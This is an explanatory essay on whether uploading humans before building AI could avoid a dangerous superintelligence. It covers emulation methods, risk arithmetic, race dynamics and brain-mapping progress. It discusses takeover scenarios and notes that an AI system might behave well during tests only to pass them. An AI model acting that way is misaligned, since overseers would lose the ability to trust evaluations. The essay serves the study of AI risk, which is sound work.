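# Uploading humans before building AI: could a gradual path to posthuman intelligence avoid a dangerous AI?

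## What is the plan to upload humans before building AI?

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, is a hypothetical technology for copying a human mind into a computer. Nobody has yet uploaded a person, and neuroscientists disagree about whether it will ever be possible. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence still see uploading as a safety plan. They would copy volunteers into computers, improve the copies a little at a time, and leave the problem of superhuman intelligence to the copies. The first minds smarter than any human would then be uploaded humans, so nobody would have to gamble on a machine built from scratch, whose goals might be nothing like ours.

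### What an upload is

An upload is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating it. A brain in state x(t) at time t, receiving sensory input I, moves to its next state by some rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its behaviour depends on its state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own state X and rule F simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, up to a relabelling of the states, so that the same behaviour comes about in the same way.

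A chatbot that had learned someone's turns of phrase from their letters would at best meet the weaker standard. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that even a recording of everything a person ever saw and did would yield an emulation. Such a recording holds fewer than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses (junctions where one neuron signals to another), each with its own strength, spread among some 10²² possible connections.

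Taken literally, though, the definition is too strict. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a model that starts with a tiny error will eventually diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom use a weaker test, in which the model's errors must stay smaller than the noise already present in a living brain. An upload that passes will act in ways the person might have acted, but it won't predict exactly what they would have done.

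The philosopher David Chalmers argues that an upload would be conscious, but he is unsure whether it would be the same person as the original (Chalmers 2014, *Mind Uploading*). Volunteers have good reason to care about that. The safety plan depends first on how uploads behave, and Sandberg and Bostrom think that engineers could reproduce behaviour without settling any deep metaphysical question.

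### Scan, translate, run

Making an upload takes three steps, and the first is to scan the brain. The methods that look most feasible destroy the brain, because technicians preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice with an electron microscope. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford roughly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres can measure 50 nanometres across or less. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives an estimate of about five years and $100 million for mapping even a whole mouse brain.

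Software then has to turn the images into a working model. It corrects distortions, fills gaps, follows each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates how each part responds to signals. The last step is probably the hardest, because an image of a synapse shows its shape but not its behaviour. BrainFacts' *heads in the cloud* compares this to a photograph of a sports car, which can't show what it is like to press the accelerator. Biologists published the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the detailed electrical measurements were still missing.

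Finally, a computer runs the model. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites an estimate that running one person at normal speed would likely take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ arithmetical operations per second. The estimate is very rough, since the top of that range is ten million times the bottom. The upload also needs a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings. Hanson (1994) writes in *If Uploads Come First* that an upload without a connection to the world would probably go mad.

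In principle, none of these steps requires a theory of intelligence. Engineers would need a full list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Hanson compares this to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can do it without understanding how the program works. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some functional understanding would be necessary in practice, at least to know which data matter and to test the result. They also assume what they call scale separation, meaning that somewhere between single atoms and whole brain regions there is a level below which the details don't affect what the brain does. If there is no such level, they write, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

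A newly uploaded person would have the same poorly understood brain, now running on unfamiliar hardware, so they might understand their own mind no better than the rest of us understand ours.

### The alternative: AI from scratch

A de novo AI is one that engineers design or train from scratch, without copying any individual brain. Sotala notes that it may have little or no resemblance to the human psyche. Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI falls between de novo AI and uploading because it borrows mechanisms or data from brains without copying any person. This category matters because unfinished work on uploading could help engineers build such an AI, and Sandberg and Bostrom count such spin-offs among the benefits of the research.

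The worry about de novo AI goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which Chalmers (2010) restates with explicit premises in *The Singularity*. A machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better machine, which could design another. In an intelligence explosion, minds improve minds in this way, and each round makes the next easier. Nothing in the process guarantees that the resulting mind cares about people. Sotala sees a strong possibility that only a very narrow subset of the goals an AI could achieve would produce a world that humans liked, and Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, add that it is difficult to specify what we want. Even the goal of playing chess well might end in catastrophe if a powerful enough machine hoarded the world's resources to play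 better, an example that Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, take from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. They also note that some people think humans may never build a machine capable of starting such a process.

A dangerous AI is one that could overpower humanity and whose goals do not protect human interests. A safe AI has similar power, but its goals do protect those interests. Older texts call these "unFriendly" and "Friendly" AI, terms from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early attempt to describe how a benevolent AI might work.

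Developers could accept all of this and race anyway. If the first AI to pull ahead can dominate every later one, finishing second is worth very little. The winner might even become a singleton, a single decision-making authority of any form that no rival can challenge. Good intentions would not prevent the race, because each group can tell itself that the world will be better off if its own careful people win than if somebody careless does. Every month a group spends on caution also gives its competitors a month's advantage.

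### How the idea developed

In 1929, J. D. Bernal imagined artificial parts slowly taking over the work of the brain, an idea Sandberg and Bostrom consider a distant forerunner of uploading. They credit the roboticist Hans Moravec with the first popular technical account, in *Mind Children* (1988), which describes software replacing a conscious brain neuron by neuron.

Hanson, an economist, asked in 1994 what would happen if AI proved to be one of the hardest design tasks humans had ever attempted while computers and neuroscience kept improving. Uploads would then arrive first by default. They could do human work, so making them would be profitable. Engineers who can read out an upload's state can also write it into a second machine, which would allow one person to be copied into a group of uploads called a copy clan. Hanson predicted a population explosion and falling wages. He was making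 a forecast rather than proposing a precaution, since uploads come first in his scenario because AI is hard to build, without anyone delaying it.

Five years later, in an email exchange in *>H*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked whether the first superhuman mind should be a human or an AI. He was already sceptical of the human route because he thought that uploading a person would itself require a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky (2008) describes the plan much more fully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He imagines someone who is nervous about AI and would rather humanity met the challenge of superintelligence by scanning individual people neuron by neuron and then upgrading them, "slowly but surely", until they are super-smart.

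Yudkowsky describes the plan in order to argue against it, and he calls it a deliberately extreme case. His main objection is that we cannot count on technologies to arrive in the order we find reassuring. His description is one of the clearest statements of the proposal, but as an opponent he had no reason to fill in the details that might have made it work.

### Two versions of the plan

One of those missing details is what the uploads are for. In one version, they become superhumanly intelligent themselves through enhancement, which means changing an upload so that it thinks better, not just faster. As Sotala describes it, an upload could imitate in software the effects of a drug or brain surgery, try the change on thousands of copies of itself, watch them over a long period and keep only what helped. After enough rounds, the result would be a posthuman, a mind descended from a human but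 with abilities far beyond any human's.

The last stage is fully reflective intelligence, which belongs to a mind that can inspect, understand and rewrite all its own workings, including its goals. Bostrom's term "autopotent" is close to this, and *Singularity Fun Theory* defines it as total self-awareness and total self-modification. An upload that reached this stage would not need a separate AI, because it would already be what people hoped or feared AI would become. What it did next would depend on its goal system, which is whatever in a mind determines what it wants and how it weighs those wants. Humans have no single explicit list of goals that someone could record before each enhancement and check afterwards. This leads to the fear of value drift, which is a change in what a mind or a population wants that its earlier self would not have endorsed.

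In the other version, the uploads stay near human and use their speed to design a safe AI. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. With invented numbers as an illustration, twenty researchers at that speed would do 40,000 person-years of thinking in two calendar years.

It is unclear how much faster uploads could run. Adding processors speeds up only the work that can be done in parallel. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, by which n processors speed up a program by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the work that runs in parallel. If f were 0.99 (again an invented figure), a thousand processors would make the program only about 91 times faster. Brains are massively parallel, which is encouraging, but nobody knows f for an upload. Hanson adds that ordinary computers would seem slow to a fast upload, which would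 be a problem for researchers who mostly run programs on them. Chalmers treats speed and insight as independent, so a problem beyond human ability might stay beyond the ability of a fast human.

The two versions carry different risks. Uploads that make themselves much smarter have to keep their human goals while their minds change enormously. Uploads that stay near human level change less, but they still finish by building an AI, so their version postpones the original gamble and puts better-prepared people in charge of it. A similar current proposal involves no uploading. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for genetically engineering "supergeniuses" who would help the world through the transition to superintelligence.

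### Two senses of "gradual"

People who favour the plan describe it as gradual, which can mean two unrelated things. One is that each person is uploaded gradually. Chalmers discusses a procedure in which a tiny device attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. He argues that consciousness would survive this, because it seems incredible that experience would vanish with one particular neuron, and nearly as incredible that it would fade while the person noticed nothing and behaved normally. Sandberg and Bostrom do not expect the first uploads to be made this way. The device would have to work seamlessly inside living, changing tissue, and anyone with that technology could use it to scan a brain by taking it apart.

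"Gradual" can also refer to how quickly a whole community of uploads enhances itself. Each enhancement is small, there is time to notice when one has gone wrong, and nobody gets so far ahead that the others could not stop them. This pace doesn't depend on the upload method, since people who went through the slicing machine in one session could spend a century on modest improvements, and someone uploaded one neuron at a time could enhance recklessly within days. The hope of avoiding a dangerous AI rests on the community's pace, while neuron-by-neuron replacement mostly affects whether the volunteer survives.

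### What the plan needs

Barrett and Baum list uploading as one way to reduce the risk from AI, but warn that it may come too late and that enhanced humans might build an unsafe AI themselves. Including copying and enhancing the uploads, the plan has five requirements, all of which must hold. If each had an 80 percent chance, an invented figure, and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

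1. Uploading comes first. If somebody builds a dangerous AI while brain scanning is still a laboratory project, there will be no uploads to help.
2. The copies are faithful. Hanson expects that early models which get details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would go crazy. A subtler error might leave a mind that talks like the volunteer and lacks the volunteer's restraint.
3. The uploads do not race. Rival groups of uploads would have the same motives for hurrying towards AI as rival companies or states, and more subjective time in which to act on them.
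4. They see the danger of AI before they build it. Greater intelligence brings both the ability to create an AI and the ability to foresee what it would do, and the foresight has to arrive first.
5. Enhancement preserves their goals. Uploads that stay near human lean on this less heavily, but a thousand subjective years could change what a person wants without any enhancement at all.

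## Why might uploaded humans be safer than an AI built from scratch?

Uploading people is worth the trouble only if uploads would be less dangerous than the AI that somebody would otherwise build. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons to expect this, taken from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People and uploads would understand each other, because both would have long experience of human minds. Uploads would inherit human values. The takeoff, or climb from human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence, would be slower. Mineault and colleagues explain the slower takeoff by the enormous investment in scanners needed to copy a brain. Outsiders could see that coming, while a clever insight might produce an AI built from scratch with little warning.

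They also find a flaw in each reason. We may be unable to follow a mind that runs much faster than ours. Human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power. Crude early emulations could speed up work on better ones, so progress might be fast after all. They reply that uploads need only be safer than the alternatives. That seems the right standard for choosing between two dangerous technologies, but the answer then depends on which kind of AI uploads are compared with.

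### Human values without a definition

Uploading avoids the difficulty of specifying what humans want. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, asks how anyone would explicitly define fairness or happiness for an AI built from scratch. A faithful copy of a volunteer who cares about fairness will care about it too, even if the engineers can't define it, just as a copy of a French speaker will speak French even if none of the engineers do.

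An upload would also start inside, or near, the narrow range of goals that humans could live with. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, counted this as an attraction but illustrated the drawback with a picture of marching soldiers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.)

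An uploaded human would inherit human values, but *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an emulated brain may still be less moral than the original because its surroundings and abilities will be so different. For example, a bookkeeper may be honest partly because she cares about her clients and partly because auditors check her work. A brain scan would copy her concern for the clients but not the auditors' checks.

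*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) presents a more optimistic version of the argument in a hypothetical case. A company is preparing to emulate a human brain, and some observers are reassured because humanity has a "mostly non-catastrophic track record" of aligning human brains to human values. But that record comes from people who grew up in families, lived under laws and had roughly equal powers, and none of them could think 1,000 times faster than those enforcing the laws. The inherited-values argument is therefore strongest for a new upload living much as it did before, and weaker for the powerful uploads that the plan requires later.

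### A known kind of mind

An AI built from scratch to an unknown design might be easier to make safe than an upload, or much harder. Uploads are one narrow kind of mind, and we already know a good deal about how such minds behave. That knowledge lets people test for dangers and prepare for them, though it doesn't make the dangers smaller.

Current AI is hard to test reliably. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) explains that a limited set of observations can't show how a system will behave in every situation it later meets. A system might also behave well during tests just to pass them. The review suggests that emulation-based AI would arguably be safer because its cognition would be closer to a human's. Eth adds that psychology and psychiatry could help find antisocial uploads.

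People can fool psychiatrists too. As a remedy, Salamon describes restarting an upload from the same saved state and testing it again, which a psychiatrist can't do with a patient. Examiners could offer the upload a bribe in 500 different settings, and each time it would have no memory of the other offers. She compares this degree of control to a panopticon, a prison where inmates can be watched at any moment, and admits that moral objections might rule it out.

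The evidence also becomes less useful as uploads change. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, points out that we know less about how modified emulations would behave, and that engineers could design an AI specifically so that they understood it. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, says he would like developers to be able to prove theorems about how a system will behave as its intelligence grows. An AI with such proofs might well be safer than an upload. *AGI Safety Literature Review* calls it an open question whether any research will produce guarantees more trustworthy than a brain emulation.

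Salamon argues that people could build more of the safety infrastructure before uploading existed, because uploads would be more or less human. Some of the questions are already clear enough to debate. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether an upload would have to honour a contract that only the original person signed. *3. Uploading*, a 2023 post in a series on AI and ethics, proposes that all the copies of one person should share a single vote. Nobody can write equally specific rules for an AI whose design is still unknown.

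Rules such as a limit on copying emulations would work only if the computers running them were secure, since a thief could otherwise copy the files. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that publishing emulation technology openly would make it safer if these computers can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness.

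Expensive scanners are one reason to expect a slower takeoff. Another is the brain's messy architecture, which Eth expects to limit how quickly an upload could improve itself. He also observes that the world already has seven billion beings of human-level intelligence and none of them has taken over. But an upload, unlike any of them, might be able to make a thousand copies of itself overnight. *Superintelligence 27* adds that a slower takeoff might give people better control but would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge.

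### Does a working copy have to be a good copy?

Another argument for uploads is that developers would have less to gain by sacrificing safety for speed. An AI can be very capable and still have terrible goals, so a company in a hurry can skip the work on goals and still have a product. Uploading is closer to all-or-nothing, because the engineers are trying to reproduce one particular brain and a badly wrong copy probably won't function at all. If a working copy is nearly always close to the original, it will also have nearly the same motives. Governments could then concentrate on managing finished uploads, whereas they would have to supervise the design of an AI built from scratch.

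Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that uploads would be safer. He accepts that a good enough process could preserve all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but he thinks a cruder process would probably come first and yield a "distorted human-ish mind". *Superintelligence 27* adds that copying someone's values might take higher fidelity than making an economically useful worker. A company could then sell uploads that were excellent accountants but had lost some of the original person's compassion, which would bring back the temptation to cut corners.

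Eth argues that small errors may be tolerable because the brain is resilient to small perturbations. This conflicts with the all-or-nothing argument, because if a brain can keep working despite many errors, the fact that a copy works is weaker evidence that it is accurate. Testers would notice errors that damage restraint or kindness if those errors also damaged ordinary competence. Nobody has a human upload to examine, so for now we can only guess whether they would.

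Eth's graph of safety against similarity to the brain is J-shaped. As similarity increases, safety falls at first, because brain-like systems are messier and harder to align with chosen values. It rises steeply only when the system is similar enough to have human values of its own. A badly distorted upload might be near the bottom of the curve.

### World A and World B

One comparison from the online debate about uploading assumes that safe AI and uploads are equally easy to make. In World A, scientists build an AI that they believe is safe, examine it as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In World B, 1,000 of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople are uploaded. If the scientists in World A are wrong, nobody can correct the mistake, whereas if a few of the uploads in World B turn out to be ruthless, the others can stop them.

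Suppose 1 percent of the candidates are ruthless and nobody can tell which ones. World B's 1,000 uploads would then include ten ruthless ones on average, and the chance of having none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But about 990 of the uploads would want to stop the ruthless ones, and if everyone runs at the same speed, those 990 would do 99 hours of thinking for every hour that the ten do.

If one of the ten runs at 1,000 times human speed while everyone else stays at normal speed, that person lives 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, and the other 999 uploads live 999 between them. Starting early has a similar effect. An upload who runs at that speed and starts a month before the others has about 83 subjective years alone. In either case, the majority can no longer be sure of stopping whoever is ahead, so the outcome depends on who that is.

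A leader decided by chance has a 1 percent probability of being ruthless. But ruthless people may be more willing to cheat on the tests or break a speed limit. If each of them were five times as likely as anyone else to become the leader, the probability would be 50 in 1,040, or nearly 5 percent. World B might still be the better choice if the scientists in World A are wrong more often than that. Its advantage would then come from the rarity of ruthless people, because the uploads could no longer check one another.

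Copying weakens the check in World B in another way, because the check depends on having many different people. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. If World B made its 1,000 uploads by copying 20 people 50 times each, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one of the 20 was ruthless, in which case at least 50 ruthless uploads would probably act together. A thousand AIs copied from one design would be worse still, since they would all share any flaw in the design.

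*Uploading Brain into Computer* proposes uploading a team of AI safety researchers simultaneously, so that no single rogue upload gets a head start. Speed and copying would still have to be controlled separately. A more hopeful mailing-list post, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, argues that enhancing emulations would be slow compared with the pace of their own society, so a single agent would be unlikely to dominate. It makes some exceptions for mass copying and copy clans.

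### Are humans safe enough?

*3. Uploading* argues that a mind with human values isn't automatically aligned with humanity, because someone can have ordinary human desires and care very little about anybody else's. It gives Joseph Stalin as an example. If people were naturally aligned with one another, it notes, societies wouldn't need locks or law enforcement. The post estimates that a few percent of people are sociopaths or psychopaths, but power corrupts, so even a very moral person with superhuman abilities might become a "micromanaging prescriptive autocrat". An upload with an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against a tyrant with an IQ of 10,000.

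The post concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI, and that uploads would need a safe AI, smarter than any of them, to police them. Safe AI would then have to come before uploading, which reverses the plan. But the comparison is uneven, because the post assumes uploading happens without safe AI, while allowing that researchers developing AI may still find out how to make it safe. If they fail in both cases, the choice is between powerful humans and a powerful dangerous AI. The post itself says that people are generally less badly misaligned than a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips.

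The point about power is harder to answer. The invented 1 percent in World B described people with ordinary abilities, and the share who would become ruthless after gaining enormous power could be much larger. The post says that only a tiny proportion of autocrats have been anything like well aligned with their citizens' well-being, but adds that autocrats may be a biased sample because people who fight their way to absolute power are not typical. A carefully chosen volunteer might do better, but nobody has tested this at anything close to that level of power, and it would be reckless to count on it.

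One commenter on the post replies that researchers could edit, monitor and control an upload, and that full access to every part of the emulated brain might let them produce something better aligned than a relatively unfamiliar neural network. The commenter admits that enslaving and experimenting on a humanlike mind would be "pretty dystopian" and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. However, the more researchers edit the volunteer's motives, the more they lose the original advantage of copying motives that already worked.

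A failure with uploads could also be worse than a failure with AI. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, while a cruel human ruler might keep victims alive to hurt them. So someone who fears extreme suffering more than extinction might not choose uploads, even if they are less likely to go wrong.

### Two dangers instead of one

Even decent uploads might only delay the original problem. Salamon says a world of uploads is not stable, because if human researchers can design AGI, uploads can design it faster. Unless research stops for good, the uploads will eventually build an AI from scratch or turn themselves into something equally powerful.

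Eth describes Bostrom's objection to developing uploads first. The architecture of the human brain limits what an upload can become, while an AI built from scratch has no such limit and so will ultimately be more powerful. Humanity will have to face the arrival of that AI whichever comes first. If AI comes first and is safe, uploads can follow without adding much danger. If uploads come first, humanity has to survive their arrival and then the arrival of AI.

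A little arithmetic shows what uploads would have to achieve. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if biological humans build de novo AI, u the risk from the arrival of uploads, and b the later risk from AI in a world that already has uploads. Then uploads first is the safer order if

u + (1 − u)b < a.

With the invented values a = 30 percent and u = 10 percent, b has to be below about 22 percent, so uploads would have to reduce the danger from AI by more than a quarter. If u were 25 percent, b would have to be below about 7 percent. *Superintelligence 27* reports that Bostrom thinks uploads would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that the total risk is unclear once the second transition is added.

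### Eth's case for uploads first

Eth accepts that there would be a second transition and that it would be much riskier than the first. In the inequality, he thinks u is small and b is well below a, partly because society could choose intelligent and ethical people to upload. He expects most people to prefer uploading those more ethical than themselves, especially with so much at stake.

Eth also explains how this could fail. In Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by uploads, employers copy whichever workers are most profitable. Eth concedes that this pressure would presumably be stronger than any preference for ethical people. Hanson expects these workers to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes, and there is weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding. These traits would help with AI safety, but the economy would also be fiercely competitive,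 and firms might treat safeguards as optional.

Eth's next reason is that if a team of highly competent uploads can't create a safe AI, biological humans are even less likely to succeed. This seems right if both groups have enough time, but it doesn't show that the uploads would finish the safety work before somebody built a dangerous AI. If uploading makes all research 1,000 times faster, safety research and AI development speed up equally, so safety research is no more likely to finish first.

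So Eth needs reasons why uploads would help safety more than they would help AI development, and Salamon offers one. She cites Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, as computers improve. If uploads ran faster on each new generation of computers, the computers would not seem to them to get any faster, so the uploads would have more time to think about an AI while it ran. This helps most if dangerous AI depends on computing power and safety depends on careful thought, because the slow-seeming computers Hanson warned about would also delay safety experiments.

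Eth adds that fast uploads could supply far more of the human feedback that some methods use to teach an AI human values. But the AI would learn the values of the uploads giving the feedback, so it would matter a great deal whether employers had chosen them for their kindness or their productivity.

The most persuasive reason may be that uploads would narrow the gap between the AI and the minds trying to control it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, control is probably easier when that gap is smaller, and AI's arrival should be less explosive if uploads are already numerous and fast. This would help even if the uploads were no more ethical than we are, provided they didn't use the advantage to race one another. The group that led in uploading might also have a long lead, giving it time to work on AI undisturbed.

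Eth adds the condition that efforts to speed up uploading must not make brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive first. Even if that condition holds, whether uploading first is safer depends heavily on how dangerous AI would be without uploads. *Superintelligence 27* lists pessimism about humans solving the control problem as one reason to favour promoting emulation, and the inequality shows why. If a is 80 percent and u is 10 percent, uploading first is safer as long as b is below about 78 percent, so under pessimistic assumptions uploads would need to make AI only slightly less dangerous.

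## Could uploading arrive before dangerous AI?

Uploading can protect people from a dangerous AI only if it comes first, which looks unlikely at the current pace. Researchers have yet to copy a worm's nervous system faithfully, while some AI developers hope to automate their own research by 2028. The plan therefore requires delaying AI for a very long time, greatly speeding up brain research, or doing some of both.

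### Yudkowsky's argument about order

Yudkowsky (2008) argued that anyone able to upload and upgrade a human would already have had the means to build an AI. His first reason is that an emulation needs far more useful computing power than the brain contains, because it has to reproduce every accident of biology that affects how the brain processes information, while an AI designer can leave those accidents out.

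He thought the most likely way to scan a brain neuron by neuron was molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom. The same technology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains combined. So the first upload would arrive in a world with more than enough computing power for AI.

Yudkowsky also argues that people who could upload a human, upgrade the upload and keep it sane would probably have far better cognitive science than AI requires. By the time scanners can capture a brain well enough to run it as software, researchers will have spent some years trying to understand detailed scans of neural circuits. Upgrading the upload takes even more knowledge, because engineers must know what the high-level parts of the brain do and how each contributes to intelligence. Keeping the person sane is also difficult because the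 brain did not evolve to be easily modified, and merely changing the balance of its signalling chemicals can trigger schizophrenia.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration compares building a Boeing 747 from scratch with enlarging a living bird in stages, without killing it, until it is as big and as fast as the airliner. Building a 747 is hard, but engineers enlarging the bird would also need to understand aerodynamics, and they would have to work around everything evolution had built into the bird. He thinks it would be easier to build the airliner first and let it, "metaphorically speaking, upgrade the bird".

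The comparison is a good argument against having uploads make themselves superhuman. It is a weaker argument against having them stay near human level and work on AI safety, because someone who only wants another bird can copy one without learning aerodynamics.

Parts of the argument are also out of date. Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that ordinary improvements in microscopes might be enough to scan a brain, and researchers have taken that route, so uploading may be possible without the nanotechnology that would also provide enormous computers. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to uploading either. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. The computer was roughly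 large enough, but the simulated neurons were very simple, and the designers estimated the connections between them from medical scans that can't show individual synapses.

Yudkowsky didn't claim to be certain whether enhanced humans or AI would come first, but he said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced humans did and then built a safe AI. He argued more firmly that neglecting AI safety while waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal if AI is the easier of the two, though it would do no harm if AI is far harder.

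### Hanson's premise in 2026

Hanson started from the opposite guess, that computers would match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program human-level intelligence. If so, engineers could copy a human brain before they could design an equally intelligent AI.

The disagreement was partly about whether engineers have to understand intelligence to create it. Developers of today's leading AI systems mostly didn't. They used a learning procedure and enormous amounts of data to produce systems whose inner workings they only partly understand. Hanson had expected uploading to be the way to proceed without a theory of intelligence, but AI developers found another. This also weakens the step about cognitive science in Yudkowsky's argument, but it supports his conclusion, because AI needed even less theory than he supposed.

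Part of Hanson's premise may still hold. He allowed that computers might beat people at many specific tasks while human labour stayed valuable, and that still describes the world fairly well. OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that they work under human direction and people still set the priorities. The remaining human contribution may prove very hard to automate, but for uploads to come first by default, it would have to stay hard to automate until emulation succeeds.

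### How much of a brain researchers can map

By September 2025, the largest nervous system with a complete, checked wiring diagram was an adult male fruit fly's, with about 166,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also report two partial maps of larger brains. One team imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain, and found roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people had fully checked only about 2 percent of those neurons. Another team imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, or 0.00007 percent of a brain, and its first release included 104 checked cells out of some 16,000.

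Even a complete wiring diagram gives little information about how strongly neurons affect one another, because electron microscopes show few of the molecules that determine this. In the worm *C. elegans*, researchers used light to activate neurons in the head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because chemicals also carry signals outside the synapses.

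Researchers therefore want recordings of living brains as well. The usual method is to make neurons glow when they are active and film them through a microscope. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. The best results cover about 80 percent of the brain in a larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. In a mouse, researchers can film about a million neurons, a little over 1 percent of the total, and the method is usually too slow to catch each electrical pulse. Surgeons who insert a fine electrode probe into a patient's brain can record about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes.

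Better equipment will help in small animals, but brain tissue scatters light, which limits this kind of filming to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. If they are right, engineers would have to infer how each of a volunteer's neurons behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

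Research on larval zebrafish may show whether the structure of a vertebrate brain predicts its activity. One team recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours, and in 2025 it expected to have the same fish's wiring diagram in about a year. Researchers could then check predictions from the diagram against the recording. If structure doesn't predict activity, even a perfect scan of a human brain might not be enough to produce a working upload.

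### Simulated worms and flies

The best simulated worm that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, along with 96 muscles and a body in fluid, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Its makers compared five of the neurons with electrical recordings from real cells, then adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled that of living worms.

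That is real progress, but it isn't a copy of any worm. BAAIWorm does not reproduce the animal's other behaviours. The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules, and none of the worm models includes them. A living worm can learn to associate a smell with food, but OpenWorm, which started in 2011, still listed learning as a future goal.

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict a worm's brain activity from recordings, without modeling the biology. Networks trained on data from 284 worms made good predictions for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

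Simulated flies have done better in some ways. In 2024, a team turned the wiring of a female fly's brain into a model with over 127,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. They tuned only one number, which set the strength of every synapse. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its feeding tube. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91 percent agreed with experiments on real flies.

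This result is encouraging for uploading because so much came from the wiring alone. But the fly's feeding and grooming circuits are among its better-understood ones, and the experimenters chose which neurons to activate. The simulated brain is silent unless stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also lacks a body and most of the chemicals that change how a circuit works when a fly is hungry, frightened or ready to mate. In a person, the equivalent chemicals affect mood and motivation, which a safety plan based on human values needs to copy.

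Zanichelli and colleagues scored brain models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. They also point out that the field has no standard test for whether an emulation is faithful.

### What a scan would cost

About twenty of the fastest electron microscopes could scan a mouse brain in roughly four years. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost at most $200 million. Checking the results is probably more expensive, because people have to correct the mistakes software makes when it traces each neuron through thousands of images. Correcting the nearby branches of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours, which costs around $400 even at $10 an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $1 billion to correct the whole brain.

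That is at least ten times the figure Asimov Press gives for mapping a whole mouse brain. The two figures may not conflict, because better software could remove most of the difference. A program called PATHFINDER reportedly lets people check 84 times as much material in the same time. If that result holds up on other data, a billion-dollar cost would fall to about $12 million.

A human brain is nearly 3,000 times larger than a mouse brain. By one estimate, 30,000 electron microscopes would need about a decade to scan it. At the same prices, the microscopes alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion. If checking each of the 86 billion neurons cost $400, that would add another $34 trillion, which an 84-fold improvement would reduce to about $410 billion. This arithmetic is crude, since many neurons are small and easy to trace while others are larger than any in a mouse. But it suggests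 that only governments or the largest companies could afford the first human scan.

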